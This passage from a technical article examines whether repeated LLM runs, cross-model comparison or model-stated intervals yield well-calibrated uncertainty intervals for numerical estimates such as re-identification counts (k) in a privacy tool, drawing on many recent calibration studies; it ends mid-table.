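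Resampling can still be useful, because the simple interval has the same width in bits for every post, so a writer can't use it to see that her estimate is shakier than most. But an interval built from five runs should score better than one that ignores their spread, and it's not clear from these figures that it does.

### How much could chance explain?

The comparison has only 66 posts and no error bars. The missing error bars matter less for recall than for Macro-F1.

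To judge whether one method really beats another, we can take the difference between their scores on each post. The standard error of the average difference is the standard deviation of those differences divided by √66 (about 8.1). A common rule of thumb is to take an average difference seriously if it is more than two standard errors from zero.

The 29-point gain in recall passes this test whatever the individual scores were. The difference on any post must lie between −100 and 100 points, so the standard deviation is at most about 96 and the standard error at most about 12.

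The 6.4-point gain in Macro-F1 passes the test only if the standard deviation is below about 26 points. In the simplified account of hits and misses above, the standard deviation would be about 24 points if full resampling hit every post that self-consistency hit, and about 42 if the two methods had as few hits in common as possible. The gain could therefore be real, but 66 posts may well be too few to establish it. The 1.5-point difference between self-consistency and chain of thought would pass only if the standard deviation were below 6 points, which is very unlikely, so those two methods are effectively tied.

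The model's answers also vary from run to run, so five new runs on the same posts would give different intervals, and the table reports only one set of five. Resampling the posts, as Althoubi did with benchmark problems, would give error bars for the choice of posts. Repeating the whole experiment a few times would show how much the scores depend on the runs.

### Would other texts and newer models give the same result?

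The comparison left out the chatbot conversations in the test set. Forcing BRANCH to ignore all dependencies did no harm on those texts, so full resampling, which lets the model choose the dependencies again, may help less there.

The result may also depend on the model. Zheng and colleagues tested several other models on single estimates, but built intervals only with GPT-4o. With a chain of thought, GPT-4o's large errors were mostly overestimates of k, which help the recall of an interval that starts at 1. o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, erred in the other direction. It underestimated k by more than a factor of five on 36% of texts, so an interval from 1 to five times its estimate would have contained the gold value only 64% of the time. Resampling o1-preview might well have produced narrower and more precise intervals than GPT-4o's, but with much lower recall.

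BRANCH was more accurate with o3-mini than with GPT-4o, with 73% of estimates within a factor of five compared with 67%. If better models make the same good choices on every run, full resampling could have less benefit. But the benefit could also stay the same, because 46% of o3-mini's remaining errors came from the questions, which self-consistency never revises.

Li and colleagues have since used a simplified BRANCH with the newer GPT-5-mini, but they computed single values of k, not intervals. Their version groups the details and treats those in the same group as independent once the earlier groups are known. This leaves the model fewer choices about structure, so full runs might agree with one another more closely than they do under the original pipeline.

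They checked whether messages with more identifying details got lower values of k, and found a rank correlation of −0.40. They point out that part of this correlation is built in, because the pipeline calculates k from the details it detects. The check doesn't show how close the estimates are to the true k, or how wide an interval around them should be.

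## Does the spread of a model's answers show how wrong it is?

Building an interval from repeated runs means assuming that a model's answers differ from one another about as much as they differ from the truth, which is sometimes plainly false. In *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, Brenne and Meske (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the past share prices of an unnamed online retailer (Amazon) and asked it 30 times for the average price in 2024. The answers averaged about $143, with a standard deviation of $6.61, so an interval of two standard deviations on either side runs from $130 to $156. The true average was $184.63, above the whole interval.

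The 30 single answers were off by $41.63 on average, and their mean was off by the same amount. Averaging reduces error only when some answers are too high and others too low, so all 30 must have been too low.

### Scatter and bias

We can split the error of any single run into two parts. Bias is the average error over many runs of the same question, and scatter is the run's distance from that average. If the runs are independent, the mean of n runs has an expected squared error of

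bias² + scatter² ÷ n,

where scatter now stands for the standard deviation of the runs. If the bias in the Amazon example is $41.63, the typical (root mean square) error is $42.15 with one run, $41.73 with five and $41.63 with 500.

More runs give a better estimate of the scatter. With five runs from a normal distribution, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about a third, and with 500 by about 3%. But more runs don't help us estimate the bias, which is the same in every run and so cancels out when we subtract one answer from another. Using the median instead of the mean doesn't remove the bias either, since adding $40 to every answer adds $40 to the median.

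### How much of the error do all runs share?

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) measured the two parts on 529 Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open-weight models and measured errors in powers of ten. They split the bias into an average over all questions and a remainder specific to each question.

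For the median model, the question-specific remainder made up 90.6% of the variance of the errors, and scatter made up only 9.4%. Combining thirty answers reduced the error by 1.7%, compared with the 74–79% expected if the answers had been unbiased on each question.

These shares imply that the question-specific errors have a standard deviation about 3.1 times that of the scatter, so intervals based on the scatter will be much too narrow. If both are normal and every question has the same scatter, an interval extending two standard deviations of scatter either side of the model's average answer will contain the truth about 48% of the time, instead of 95%. Real intervals could easily do worse, because with five of the 15 models, at least three of five answers were the same, or nearly the same, on at least half of the questions.

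The spread can also change a lot while the error hardly changes. When Fortuna and Bertalanič raised the temperature of four models from 0.4 to 1.0, the range covered by the middle half of the answers to a typical question grew from a factor of 1.3 to a factor of 2.7, but the error of the combined answer changed by about 1% at most. In another experiment, copies of a model revised their answers after seeing each other's. The spread of the answers fell by 93%, but the question-specific error stayed the same, so an interval built from the revised answers would have been much narrower but no better centered on the true value.

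The models in this study had at most 72 billion parameters and ran with their reasoning modes off, so the 90.6% may not apply to the strongest current models. Runs of BRANCH with GPT-4o seem to have had less of their error in common. On the Reddit posts, Zheng and colleagues found that a single run was off by 2.16 bits on average and the mean of five runs by 1.91 bits. With no bias, the formula above would give about 0.97 bits for the mean of five runs. The actual improvement suggests that about 70% of the squared error was common to all runs.

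This is only a rough estimate, because Zheng and colleagues averaged the raw values of k, which pulls the combined estimate towards the largest run. BRANCH's large errors are more often underestimates, so some of the improvement may come from this upward shift. In that case, the runs shared more than 70%.

### What the spread predicted in BRANCH

The spread can still be useful if it tends to be larger on the questions that the model gets wrong. Zheng and colleagues tested this by dividing the posts into two groups, according to whether the ratio of standard deviation to mean was below or above its average. They then checked how often the mean estimate was within a factor of five of a gold value. The percentages fit whole-number counts out of 151, the number of gold values for these posts, so we can also work out how much the gaps might owe to chance:

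| Method, with GPT-4o | Low-spread posts | High-spread posts | Gap | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRANCH, full resampling | 86.08% (68 of 79) | 48.61% (35 of 72) | 37 points | 5.3 |
| BRANCH, self-consistency | 71.28% (67 of 94) | 63.16% (36 of 57) | 8 points | 1.0 |
| Chain of thought, full resampling | 61.63% (53 of 86) | 33.85% (22 of 65) | 28 points | 3.5 |

A gap of one standard error could easily be due to chance, so there is no good evidence that the self-consistency spread predicts anything. The other two gaps are much more convincing. The last column overstates all three, though, because the 151 gold values come from only 66 posts, and an estimate that is right for one gold value will usually be right for the others on the same post. If that were always true, the gaps would be about 3.5, 0.7 and 2.3 standard errors.

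Self-consistency fixes the details and questions in advance, so its spread can't reflect the model's uncertainty about which details to count. Measuring spread by summing the answers' variances may also have hurt its performance. If the sum includes a population question, whose variance is in people squared, that one question could outweigh all the percentage questions.

With full resampling, the spread seems to reflect more than the number of details in a post. GPT-4o with BRANCH came within a factor of five of 69.53% of the gold values for texts with four or more details, slightly above its rate for all texts. But part of the link between spread and error is automatic, because the mean of five widely scattered runs is likely to be further from the truth even if the bias is no larger than on other posts.

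### Ranking is weaker than calibration

Zheng and colleagues use "well-calibrated" in a looser sense, based on these results, which show that the spread from full resampling ranks posts by difficulty. Such a ranking is useful, but it is a weaker property than calibration. If we divided every post's spread by 100, the same posts would still be above and below the average, so the table would not change. But the intervals would be a hundredth as wide and would miss nearly every gold value.

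Calibration requires spreads to be the right size as well as in the right order. The table can't be used to test their size because it applies the same factor of five to both groups. The recall of the actual intervals is closer to a test of calibration, and it was only 75% with full resampling of BRANCH.

The low-spread group could also include posts whose answers varied widely. The dividing line was a ratio of standard deviation to mean of about 1, so a post whose runs had a standard deviation of 90% of their mean counted as low-spread. The estimate was wrong for 11 of the 79 gold values in that group. A writer who saw a fairly small spread could conclude that her estimate was more reliable than most, but not that it was right.

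In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, Nan, He and colleagues (2025) scored GPT-4o's answers by how well repeated samples agreed. The scores separated right answers from wrong ones better on maths problems than on factual questions. On the grade-school maths problems of GSM8K, a randomly chosen right answer had a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one about 82% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people had typed into a search engine, the figure was 69%. Calibration was also worse on the factual questions, where the gap between confidence and actual accuracy averaged 14 percentage points, compared with 3 on the maths problems.

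Brenne and Meske gave eight numerical estimation tasks to three newer models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and ran each model 30 times per task. Five tasks were Fermi problems, and three asked for business figures such as the Amazon price. From their results, we can rank the tasks for each model by relative spread (the standard deviation of the runs divided by their median) and by the percentage error of the mean answer. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.71 for GPT-5, 0.45 for Gemini and 0.81 for Claude. With only eight tasks, a correlation needs to be above about 0.74 to be clearly different from zero, so this is weak evidence that spread ranks tasks by difficulty. Claude's mean answer on the Amazon task was 23% too low, although its spread there was smaller than on six of the other seven tasks.

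Brenne and Meske measured a different width, that of the 90% interval they asked for with each estimate. They compared it with the estimate's error, both as a share of the true value. In their abstract they give rank correlations from 0.242 to 0.568, but the lowest in their results is 0.283, for Gemini. GPT-5 had the highest. They treat the correlations as a sign that the models have some awareness of their own uncertainty, but warn that hard tasks may produce both wide intervals and large errors. The 240 answers behind each correlation come from the same eight tasks, so they provide little evidence on whether a model gives wider intervals with its worse answers to the same question.

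The wording of a question can also change the spread. Nan and colleagues asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920. Some answers named Robert Borden, who left office that July, and others named Arthur Meighen, who took over. The answers varied because "in 1920" was ambiguous, not because the model lacked the facts. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) compares three versions of 539 questions: one with a single right answer, one with several acceptable answers, and one too vague to answer. Measured uncertainty was too high when there were several acceptable answers and too low when the question was vague. In both cases, all 16 uncertainty measures in the study became worse at separating good answers from bad.

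A number like k normally has one true value, so vague wording is the bigger danger. If a post says "I work in tech" and the model always takes this to mean software developers, its estimates may be close together even though a broader reading would give a much larger k.

### Why did wider intervals score better if spread is a bad sign?

Full resampling of BRANCH gave much wider intervals than self-consistency and had the better Macro-F1. Yet with full resampling, the posts with more spread had worse estimates. These results are consistent because the F1 comparison is between two methods on the same posts, while the accuracy table compares different posts under the same method.

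Suppose an estimate is off by 1 bit on an easy post and by 4 bits on a hard one. One method's intervals extend 0.5 bits either side of the estimate on the easy post and 1 bit on the hard one, so both miss the truth. Another method's intervals extend 2 bits and 5 bits, so both contain it. Both methods give the wider interval to the post with the worse estimate, but the method with wider intervals is clearly better.

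Full resampling's wider intervals did not come from less accurate mean estimates, either. Its mean estimates were within a factor of five of the gold value for 103 of the 151 values, the same number as for self-consistency.

### The median protects against wild answers

Even when runs can't reveal the bias, combining them well can remove a lot of scatter. Chuang, Narendran and colleagues (2025), in *Probing LLM World Models*, compared four ways of getting a single estimate from ten models. Three of them used 30 samples at temperature 1 and took the median, the mean or the most common answer. The fourth used one answer at temperature 0. One set of 15 questions asked how many marbles, M&Ms or quarters fit in containers such as a shot glass. The table gives the average error as a multiple of the true value for some of the models, and for people who answered the same questions:

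| Who answered | Median | Most common answer | Mean | One answer at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 1.07 | 1.29 | 1.04 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 0.49 | 1.07 | 3.12 | 6.55 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 0.49 | 1.40 | 4,555.78 | 29.16 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1.57 | 28.11 | 80.40 | 12.81 |
| People | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.91 | – |

The median was best for all ten models on these questions. Mixtral, for example, gave 30 different answers, from 0 to 73,384, when asked how many marbles fill a one-cup measure. Because every answer was different, none was the most common, and the largest ones inflated the mean. The median was 81, and the true number was 62.

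Voting can also select an absurd answer. When asked for Tesla's revenue in the first quarter of 2024, Mistral-7B answered "0" in 9 of 30 samples because it treated the question as unanswerable. The plausible answers were spread over many values, so zero received the most votes.

The mean did about as well as the median when the answers had a natural range. For Kamala Harris's share of the vote in each US state in 2024, the mean tied with the median or slightly beat it for several models. Percentage error also favors the median on the marbles questions because it penalizes overestimates heavily.

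A median can't correct a bias, though. GPT-4's median was no better on the marbles questions than answering zero every time, which would give an average error of 1.00. On the election questions, LLaMA-2-7B's median answers implied 194 electoral votes for Donald Trump, who won 312. This was the closest estimate of the four methods, but it still heavily favored the Democrats, and Chuang and colleagues do not determine the cause.

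Fortuna and Bertalanič used the same 15 container questions and found much smaller benefits from combining answers. Combining thirty answers reduced the median model's error by 2.1%, although one model's error fell by 21.7%. The two results are compatible because the studies sampled answers and measured error differently. Chuang and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 and measured percentage error, so a few extreme answers could dominate their comparison. Fortuna and Bertalanič sampled at 0.4, took logs and capped the largest errors, which left less scatter to remove. All 14 models they tested on these questions overestimated the counts.

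Averaging five chains of thought made Zheng and colleagues' estimates of k less accurate for GPT-4o on the Reddit posts. A single chain was off by 2.72 bits on average, but the mean of five was off by 3.17 bits, and the share of estimates within a factor of five fell from 57% to 50%. Averaging the raw values probably made the usual overestimates worse. The median of five would probably have done better, but they don't report it.

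### A guarantee about the most common answer

Statistics can provide strong guarantees about what a model will usually answer. *CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) gives a procedure for checking whether an answer chosen in advance is the model's single most likely one. The procedure keeps sampling until the chosen answer is far enough ahead of the runner-up and a cautious lower estimate of that answer's probability exceeds an upper limit on the probability of any answer that hasn't appeared yet.

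The upper limit matters because the samples may, by chance, have missed a more likely answer. An answer with a probability of 30% has about a 3% chance of not appearing in ten samples, but almost no chance of being absent from 50. The user can set the probability of a false certificate to, say, 5%, and the guarantee holds whatever rule the user follows to stop sampling. The guarantee assumes that the samples are independent and that the model's probabilities stay fixed.

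Ota and colleagues state that this guarantee is "distinct from answer correctness". If a model places the writer in the wrong town on 80% of runs and gives the same wrong k on each of those runs, the procedure will correctly certify k as the most common answer. Further sampling makes that certification more secure but doesn't make k any more accurate.

### Other models can expose a confident error

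To detect a bias, we need information from outside the model. We can get it from questions with known answers or, more easily, from another model with different biases. For example, Brenne and Meske asked models what it would cost to rebuild the New York subway from scratch, with a reference answer of $450 billion. The median answers were $900 billion from GPT-5, $1.05 trillion from Gemini and $278 billion from Claude. These answers differ so much that at least one of the models must have been far off, which repeated runs of a single model might not have revealed.

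Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, turned this idea into a score for written answers. They measure how much a model's answers differ in meaning from those of other models, then subtract how much its own answers differ from one another. We can do the same with numbers. If one model's estimates of k differ from each other by 0.2 bits on average, and from another model's by 3 bits, the score is 2.8 bits. The first model's small spread is then no reason to trust it, though the score doesn't show which model is wrong.

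The researchers tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks. Wrong answers had higher cross-model disagreement than right ones, and the difference was clearest where the model's own answers agreed most. Adding this disagreement to the model's own spread identified wrong answers better than the spread alone, even when both methods used ten samples, with the first taking two from each of five models and the second taking all ten from one.

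The other models need to be about as capable as the first, or their mistakes will look like its uncertainty. They also shouldn't be near-copies of it. MIT EECS's *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* reports that taking models from different companies worked better than the more complex selection schemes the researchers tried. The method did best on questions with a single correct answer, so it suits a quantity like k.

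Pooling can also improve the interval. Brenne and Meske ran each of their three models ten times per task and averaged the lower ends and the upper ends of the stated 90% intervals. The pooled interval contained the true value on all eight tasks. Averaging 30 intervals from one model contained it on six tasks for GPT-5, six for Claude and five for Gemini. Eight tasks can't establish much, since a method with a true coverage of 75% would get all eight right about one time in ten. The pooled estimate had the smallest error on only three tasks, and a single model did better on the other five.

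### When models share a bias

On the subway question, pooling helped because Claude erred in the opposite direction from the other models. On the Amazon question, the three models roughly agreed, despite coming from different companies, and all were well below the correct answer of $184.63. The median answers were $150.50 from GPT-5, $130.50 from Gemini and $145 from Claude, and the pooled median was $147.50.

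Shared errors seem to be common. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that all 15 of their models overestimated quantities below a million and underestimated those above a billion. Even after they removed this trend, the errors of different models on the same questions had correlations of 0.60 to 0.69. They calculate that thirty answers from different models carry as much information as about 1.65 independent answers, compared with 1.10 for thirty answers from the same model. If models also tend to overestimate k when it is small, they could agree on an estimate that makes the writers who are easiest to identify seem safer than they are.

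Adding more models doesn't solve this. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that when every pair of models has the same correlation, the group's error rate can approach a fixed limit above zero as the group grows. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. The best single model was right on 90.5%.

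Comparing answers from different models may not become a more reliable check as the models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more strongly correlated among accurate models, and among models that share a developer or base architecture. Large disagreement between models is therefore good evidence that at least one is wrong, but close agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right.

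## Are intervals that a model states itself more reliable?

Intervals that a model states itself are usually much too narrow. When researchers asked for intervals at levels between 90% and 99%, the intervals contained the true value between about 6% and 80% of the time, depending on the model and the questions. A user can get a stated interval by asking the model once for, say, a 90% interval, instead of running it many times. Stated intervals could also, in principle, allow for errors that every run shares, since a model that gives the same answer every time can still state a wide range around it.

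### How often do stated intervals contain the truth?

Epstein and colleagues took their order-of-magnitude questions from Science Olympiad, a school science competition, and used 500 of them as a test set called FermiEval. Each model had to give both ends of its interval as whole-number powers of ten. The main models were small, cheap ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and their 99% intervals contained the true answer about 65% of the time on average.

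Larger and newer models did better on forecasts. Qin and Andriushchenko wrote 1,000 questions about numbers, such as the size of the year's silver shortage, that appeared in the news between September 2025 and January 2026. The models had to give 90% intervals and could search about 320,000 articles published by the end of August 2025. None of the 11 models reached 90% coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 with 76.4% and GPT-5.4 with 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 was last with 61.5%.

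Coverage also fell as the numbers grew. Most models' intervals contained more than 80% of true values between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of those above 100,000. If the same were true of k, the intervals would be most reliable for the writers who are easiest to identify, which is where reliability matters most in a privacy tool. But it may not be, because forecasting the news is a very different task from estimating k.

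Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) report the worst results in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, where they asked eleven models 400 questions about personality traits, health and jobs, such as what percentage of Germans are extremely conscientious. The models' 95% intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. Coverage was 42.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and only 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

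Some of this was bias, since the models' median estimate for percentages from a US health survey was 18.0%, while the true median was 40.3%. The wording of the prompt may also have contributed. The example prompt asks for "a 95% confidence interval", which for a survey percentage usually describes sampling error. For a share of 50% in a group of 500 people, that interval extends about 4.4 points either side. A model that interpreted the request this way would give roughly that range, even if its estimate of the share could easily be wrong by 30 points.

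Hobor and colleagues don't test this explanation, but another study fits it. In *OPENESTIMATE* (2025), Renda, Ross and colleagues computed 178 statistics from the same health survey, the same kind of job data and a database of company funding. They chose statistics that were unlikely to be in print, such as the average weight of US adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. Their prompt told models to express uncertainty about the population figure, not the variation between individuals. The models chose a probability distribution, such as a bell curve, and gave its parameters.

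With the best models, more than 80% of the true values on jobs and health were within two standard deviations of the estimate, compared with about 95% for a calibrated bell curve. Renda and colleagues even describe the models as underconfident on jobs. These models were older than those Hobor and colleagues tested, so a better prompt may account for some of the difference. But the questions also differed, and on company funding it took three standard deviations to contain 80% of the true values.

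Although coverage was reasonable, Renda and colleagues conclude that a model's distribution is only about as informative as five records drawn at random from the data. OpenAI's o4-mini was closer to the truth than a five-record estimate on 74% of the health statistics, 51% of the funding statistics and 37% of the job statistics. Against a 30-record estimate, it was closer on 38%, 51% and 9%. On CRPS, which scores the whole distribution, o4-mini was about level with five records on funding, slightly worse on health and more than twice as bad on jobs.

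### Does asking for a higher level make the interval wider?

A 95% interval should be wider than a 60% interval for the same question. Bahaj, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *Gauging Overprecision in LLMs*, tested this with two older OpenAI models on 6,926 numerical questions about company finances, medicine and general knowledge. They asked for five levels from 60% to 95% and repeated each request five times. The table gives coverage without chain-of-thought prompting:

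| Model and subject | 60% requested | 80% requested | 95% requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, finance | 7.4% | 6.5% | 6.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini, finance | 17.0% | 18.3% | 21.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 60.4% | 60.6% | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini, general knowledge | 68.9% | 68.1% | 67.1% |

On medicine, GPT-4o-mini's coverage was about 60% whatever level the researchers requested, which is the only reason it looks perfectly calibrated at 60%. On general knowledge, its 60% intervals were slightly too wide and its 95% intervals were much too narrow.

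Bahaj and colleagues also report almost no correlation between interval width and requested level. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they correlated raw widths and the true answers run into the trillions. A few enormous intervals could hide a consistent change in all the others. The flat coverage is stronger evidence. Still, the widths were not arbitrary, since relative to the size of the numbers they were largest on finance, where coverage was lowest.

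FermiEval shows the same pattern at higher confidence levels. When Epstein and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini for 90%, 95% and 99% intervals, its coverage was 63%, 59% and 64%. Its interval scores suggest that the intervals hardly changed. If they were identical at every level, each score would equal a fixed width plus 2/α times a fixed average miss. The scores at 90% and 99% (27.92 and 237.57) would then imply a width of 4.6 powers of ten, an average miss of 1.16, and a score of 51.2 at 95%, compared with the actual 55.58.

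Qin and Andriushchenko asked three newer models, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, for 80%, 90% and 95% intervals. All three gave wider intervals at higher levels, but coverage was below the requested level in every case, and the shortfall grew as the level rose.

Simply naming a level also made a difference:

| Model | Instruction | Coverage | Log interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | No level named | 68.24% | 11.44 |
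| GPT-5.4 | 90% | 75.33% | 7.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | No level named | 66.99% | 10.71 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 73.60% | 7.00 |

Lower scores are better, so the wider intervals did better here under a proper score, and their advantage did not come from a floor at 1 or a count of whole numbers. At the 90% level, moving an end slightly outwards improves the average score whenever the truth lies beyond that end more than 5% of the time. If GPT-5.4's misses were split evenly between the two ends, the truth lay beyond each end about 16% of the time when no level was named and about 12% when one was, so even wider intervals would have scored better.

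Only the rows with a named level prove overconfidence. In the other rows, the model chose its own level and might have meant to give a 70% range.

Renda and colleagues found that other changes to the request had no consequential effect on accuracy or calibration. They asked GPT-4o and o4-mini for the parameters of a distribution, for five percentiles, or for a mean and standard deviation. They also varied the system prompt (the general instructions that come before the question) and, for GPT-4o, the temperature.

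Stated intervals could still be useful if they were wider on harder questions. Qin and Andriushchenko report that, for all their models, wider intervals went with larger errors. But they divided both the width and the error by the true value, which can create this pattern by itself. If the true value is far smaller than the model's estimate, both ratios become large, even if every interval has the same width. Comparing widths and errors in bits would avoid this problem.

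### Does more reasoning help?

Many models now let users choose how much reasoning they do before answering. The results conflict. Qin and Andriushchenko gave models the forecasting questions with some background information and varied the effort:

| Model | Coverage at low effort | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 71.4% | 72.7% |
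| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% | – | 65.0% |

With 1,000 questions, the difference between two coverage figures near 70% has a standard error of about two points, or less if we compare the results question by question. Opus 4.5's gain of seven points is clearly too large to be due to chance. The other changes might be due to chance, although the log interval scores of Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro also improved with effort.

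Hobor and colleagues pooled nine reasoning models and found that more reasoning effort widened the intervals but did not significantly change coverage. Results differed between models. GPT-5.2 improved from low to medium effort and then stopped improving, while Gemini and DeepSeek appeared to do better at low effort.

That last result is mostly an artifact of which questions were answered. At low effort, DeepSeek's model was limited to 2,000 tokens and often used them up before answering, so 88.8% of its responses were invalid. Its median error on the rest was 5.9%. At high effort it answered every question, including the hard ones, and its median error was 24.2%. Gemini 3 Pro likewise failed to answer 21.5% of questions at low effort and none at high effort. Some of the extra width at high effort could have the same cause, because harder questions should have wider intervals.

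The two studies also differed in that Qin and Andriushchenko gave the models background information, while Hobor and colleagues gave none. A model can use a longer chain of thought to work through background information, but not to recover a health statistic it never learned. Pooling nine models could also hide a gain in one or two of them.

Reasoning might even make a model more overconfident. Epstein and colleagues argue in an appendix that a model becomes more certain of its answer after writing a chain of thought, because the answer then depends on the assumptions in that chain. If the model writes that 5% of a town works in tech, for example, it may stop allowing for a share of 2%. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the intervals in the study by Hobor and colleagues got wider with more effort.

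Other results are just as mixed. Renda and colleagues found no consequential effect of reasoning effort on o4-mini. When Bahaj and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o-mini's average coverage on general knowledge rose from 68% to 80%, but GPT-3.5-turbo's fell by about a point. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) measures how well a model's stated confidence matches whether its answer is right. GPT-5's Brier score (the average squared error of its stated probabilities) improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at standard effort. At high effort it was 0.121, but the difference from standard effort is well within the variation between runs.

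So it makes sense to avoid the lowest setting, where some models fail to answer. Beyond that, users have to measure the effect for each model.

### What about models from late 2026?

The closest evidence for the newest models comes from tasks in which they calculate an interval from data. Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026), in *CausalDS*, gave twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, tables of synthetic data, let them write and run code, and asked for the size of various causal effects. Of 2,231 intervals meant to have 95% coverage, only 39% contained the true value. For GPT-6 Astra, the figure was 46%.

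Among the intervals that missed the true value, 72% had an estimate close to the truth but were too narrow, and these typically needed to be 2.7 times as wide. Coverage was 79% when the tables recorded the variables directly and 29% when the measurements were noisiest.

Nearly all the failed intervals came from textbook formulas or bootstrapping, but so did most of the successful ones, so the choice of method doesn't explain which intervals failed. In their simplest form, these methods allow for the limited number of rows in a table but not for badly measured variables, which may be why coverage fell so much as the noise increased.

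Two other studies tested how confident recent models are in single answers. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-sol was about 98% confident in answers that were right about 82% of the time. By contrast, when Claude Fable 5 was at least 90% confident, its average confidence was 94.5% and it was right 94.8% of the time, although its accuracy dropped to 88.9% in a harder version of the test.

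In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra how likely it was to resolve each of 87 open conjectures in geometry. Its average answer was 62%, but it resolved 10% of them. Recent models can still be overconfident, though Fable 5's results suggest that this isn't inevitable. These results don't measure how well the models would state an interval for a number like k.

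### How can repeated runs and stated intervals be combined?

A user can also ask a model for an interval several times. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that prompting alone doesn't consistently remove overconfidence but that combining sampling with stated confidence can help. The result depends a lot on how we combine the intervals.

Suppose five runs give 90% intervals for k of 100 to 600, 150 to 900, 200 to 1,000, 300 to 2,000 and 900 to 5,000. Each is between 2.3 and 2.7 bits wide.

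| Way of combining the five intervals | Result | Width in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Average the lower ends and the upper ends, on a log scale | 241 to 1,401 | 2.5 |
| Add the variance within runs to the variance between runs | 114 to 2,970 | 4.7 |
| Take the lowest lower end and the highest upper end | 100 to 5,000 | 5.6 |

Averaging the ends gives an interval about as wide as a single one, so its width doesn't reflect the differences between runs. The second method applies the law of total variance. It treats each stated interval as a normal distribution on the log scale, averages the five variances, and adds the variance of the five midpoints. The last method, which Bahaj and colleagues call the union, takes the lowest lower end and the highest upper end.

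They took three intervals per question from GPT-4o-mini and combined them either by averaging their endpoints or by taking their union. At the 95% level, the union raised coverage from 60% to 71% on medicine, from 67% to 76% on general knowledge and from 21% to 36% on finance. Averaging changed little and slightly reduced coverage on medicine and general knowledge. They don't report how wide the unions were, so we can't tell whether the extra coverage was worth the extra width.

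They also showed the model its earlier intervals and asked it to propose a better one. Average coverage then fell from 60% to 51% on medicine and from 68% to 59% on general knowledge.

### The perception tunnel

Epstein and colleagues offer a theory of why extreme ends should help. They suppose that the model's knowledge implies a full probability distribution for the answer, but that on each run the model "perceives" only part of it and treats that part as the whole. They call this the perception tunnel.

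To see how it works, describe each possible answer by its position in the full distribution, so that position 0.05 is the value with 5% of the probability below it. Each slice holds a share β of the probability. It starts at a random position I, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 − β. When a user asks for an interval with coverage 1 − α, the model puts the lower end where α/2 of the slice lies below it. In the full distribution, that position is

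I + βα/2.

Over many runs, the lower ends are therefore spread evenly from βα/2 to βα/2 + (1 − β). Now take the α/2 quantile of these lower ends, meaning the point with a share α/2 of them below it. It is α/2 of the way along the spread, at position

βα/2 + (1 − β)α/2 = α/2.

This is exactly where the lower end should be in the full distribution. The same argument works for the upper end, with 1 − α/2 in place of α/2. We don't need to know β because it cancels out.

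For example, if β is 0.65 and the user asks for 90% intervals, the lower ends are spread between the 3.25% and 38.25% positions, a range of 35 percentage points. The point 5% of the way along that range is 3.25% + 1.75% = 5%.

A single stated interval contains β(1 − α) of the full distribution. With β at 0.65, that is 58.5% for a 90% interval, 61.8% for a 95% interval and 64.4% for a 99% interval. Coverage can't exceed 65% at any requested level, which would explain the plateau in FermiEval.

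The number of runs needed depends on the interval's level. The lowest of n evenly spread values is, on average, 1/(n + 1) of the way along the spread, so the lowest lower end reaches position α/2 on average when n = 2/α − 1. That is 19 runs for a 90% interval, 39 for 95% and 199 for 99%. The range of plain answers needs the same number of runs to contain the model's next answer at each level. With fewer runs, the union is the best available approximation. For β = 0.65 and 90% intervals, its average coverage would be 76% with three runs, 82% with five and 90% with 19.

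Even 19 runs would give only a rough answer for any one question, because about one time in ten the lowest lower end would still be above the 7% position. (Epstein and colleagues also prove that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Their formula for the variance contains 1 − β where the standard result for evenly spread values gives its square, so the estimate should converge faster than they state.)

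The theory is untested beyond the plateau, and the results of Bahaj and colleagues don't fit it well. If coverage is β(1 − α), intervals requested at 60% should contain the truth less than two thirds as often as those requested at 95%. GPT-4o-mini's intervals on medicine contained the truth equally often at both levels. A simpler explanation for flat coverage is that these models mostly ignored the requested level.

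The union also helped less than the theory predicts. The table works out β from the coverage of single 95% intervals and then calculates what the union of three should contain:

| GPT-4o-mini, 95% intervals | One interval | Union of three | Union predicted by the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
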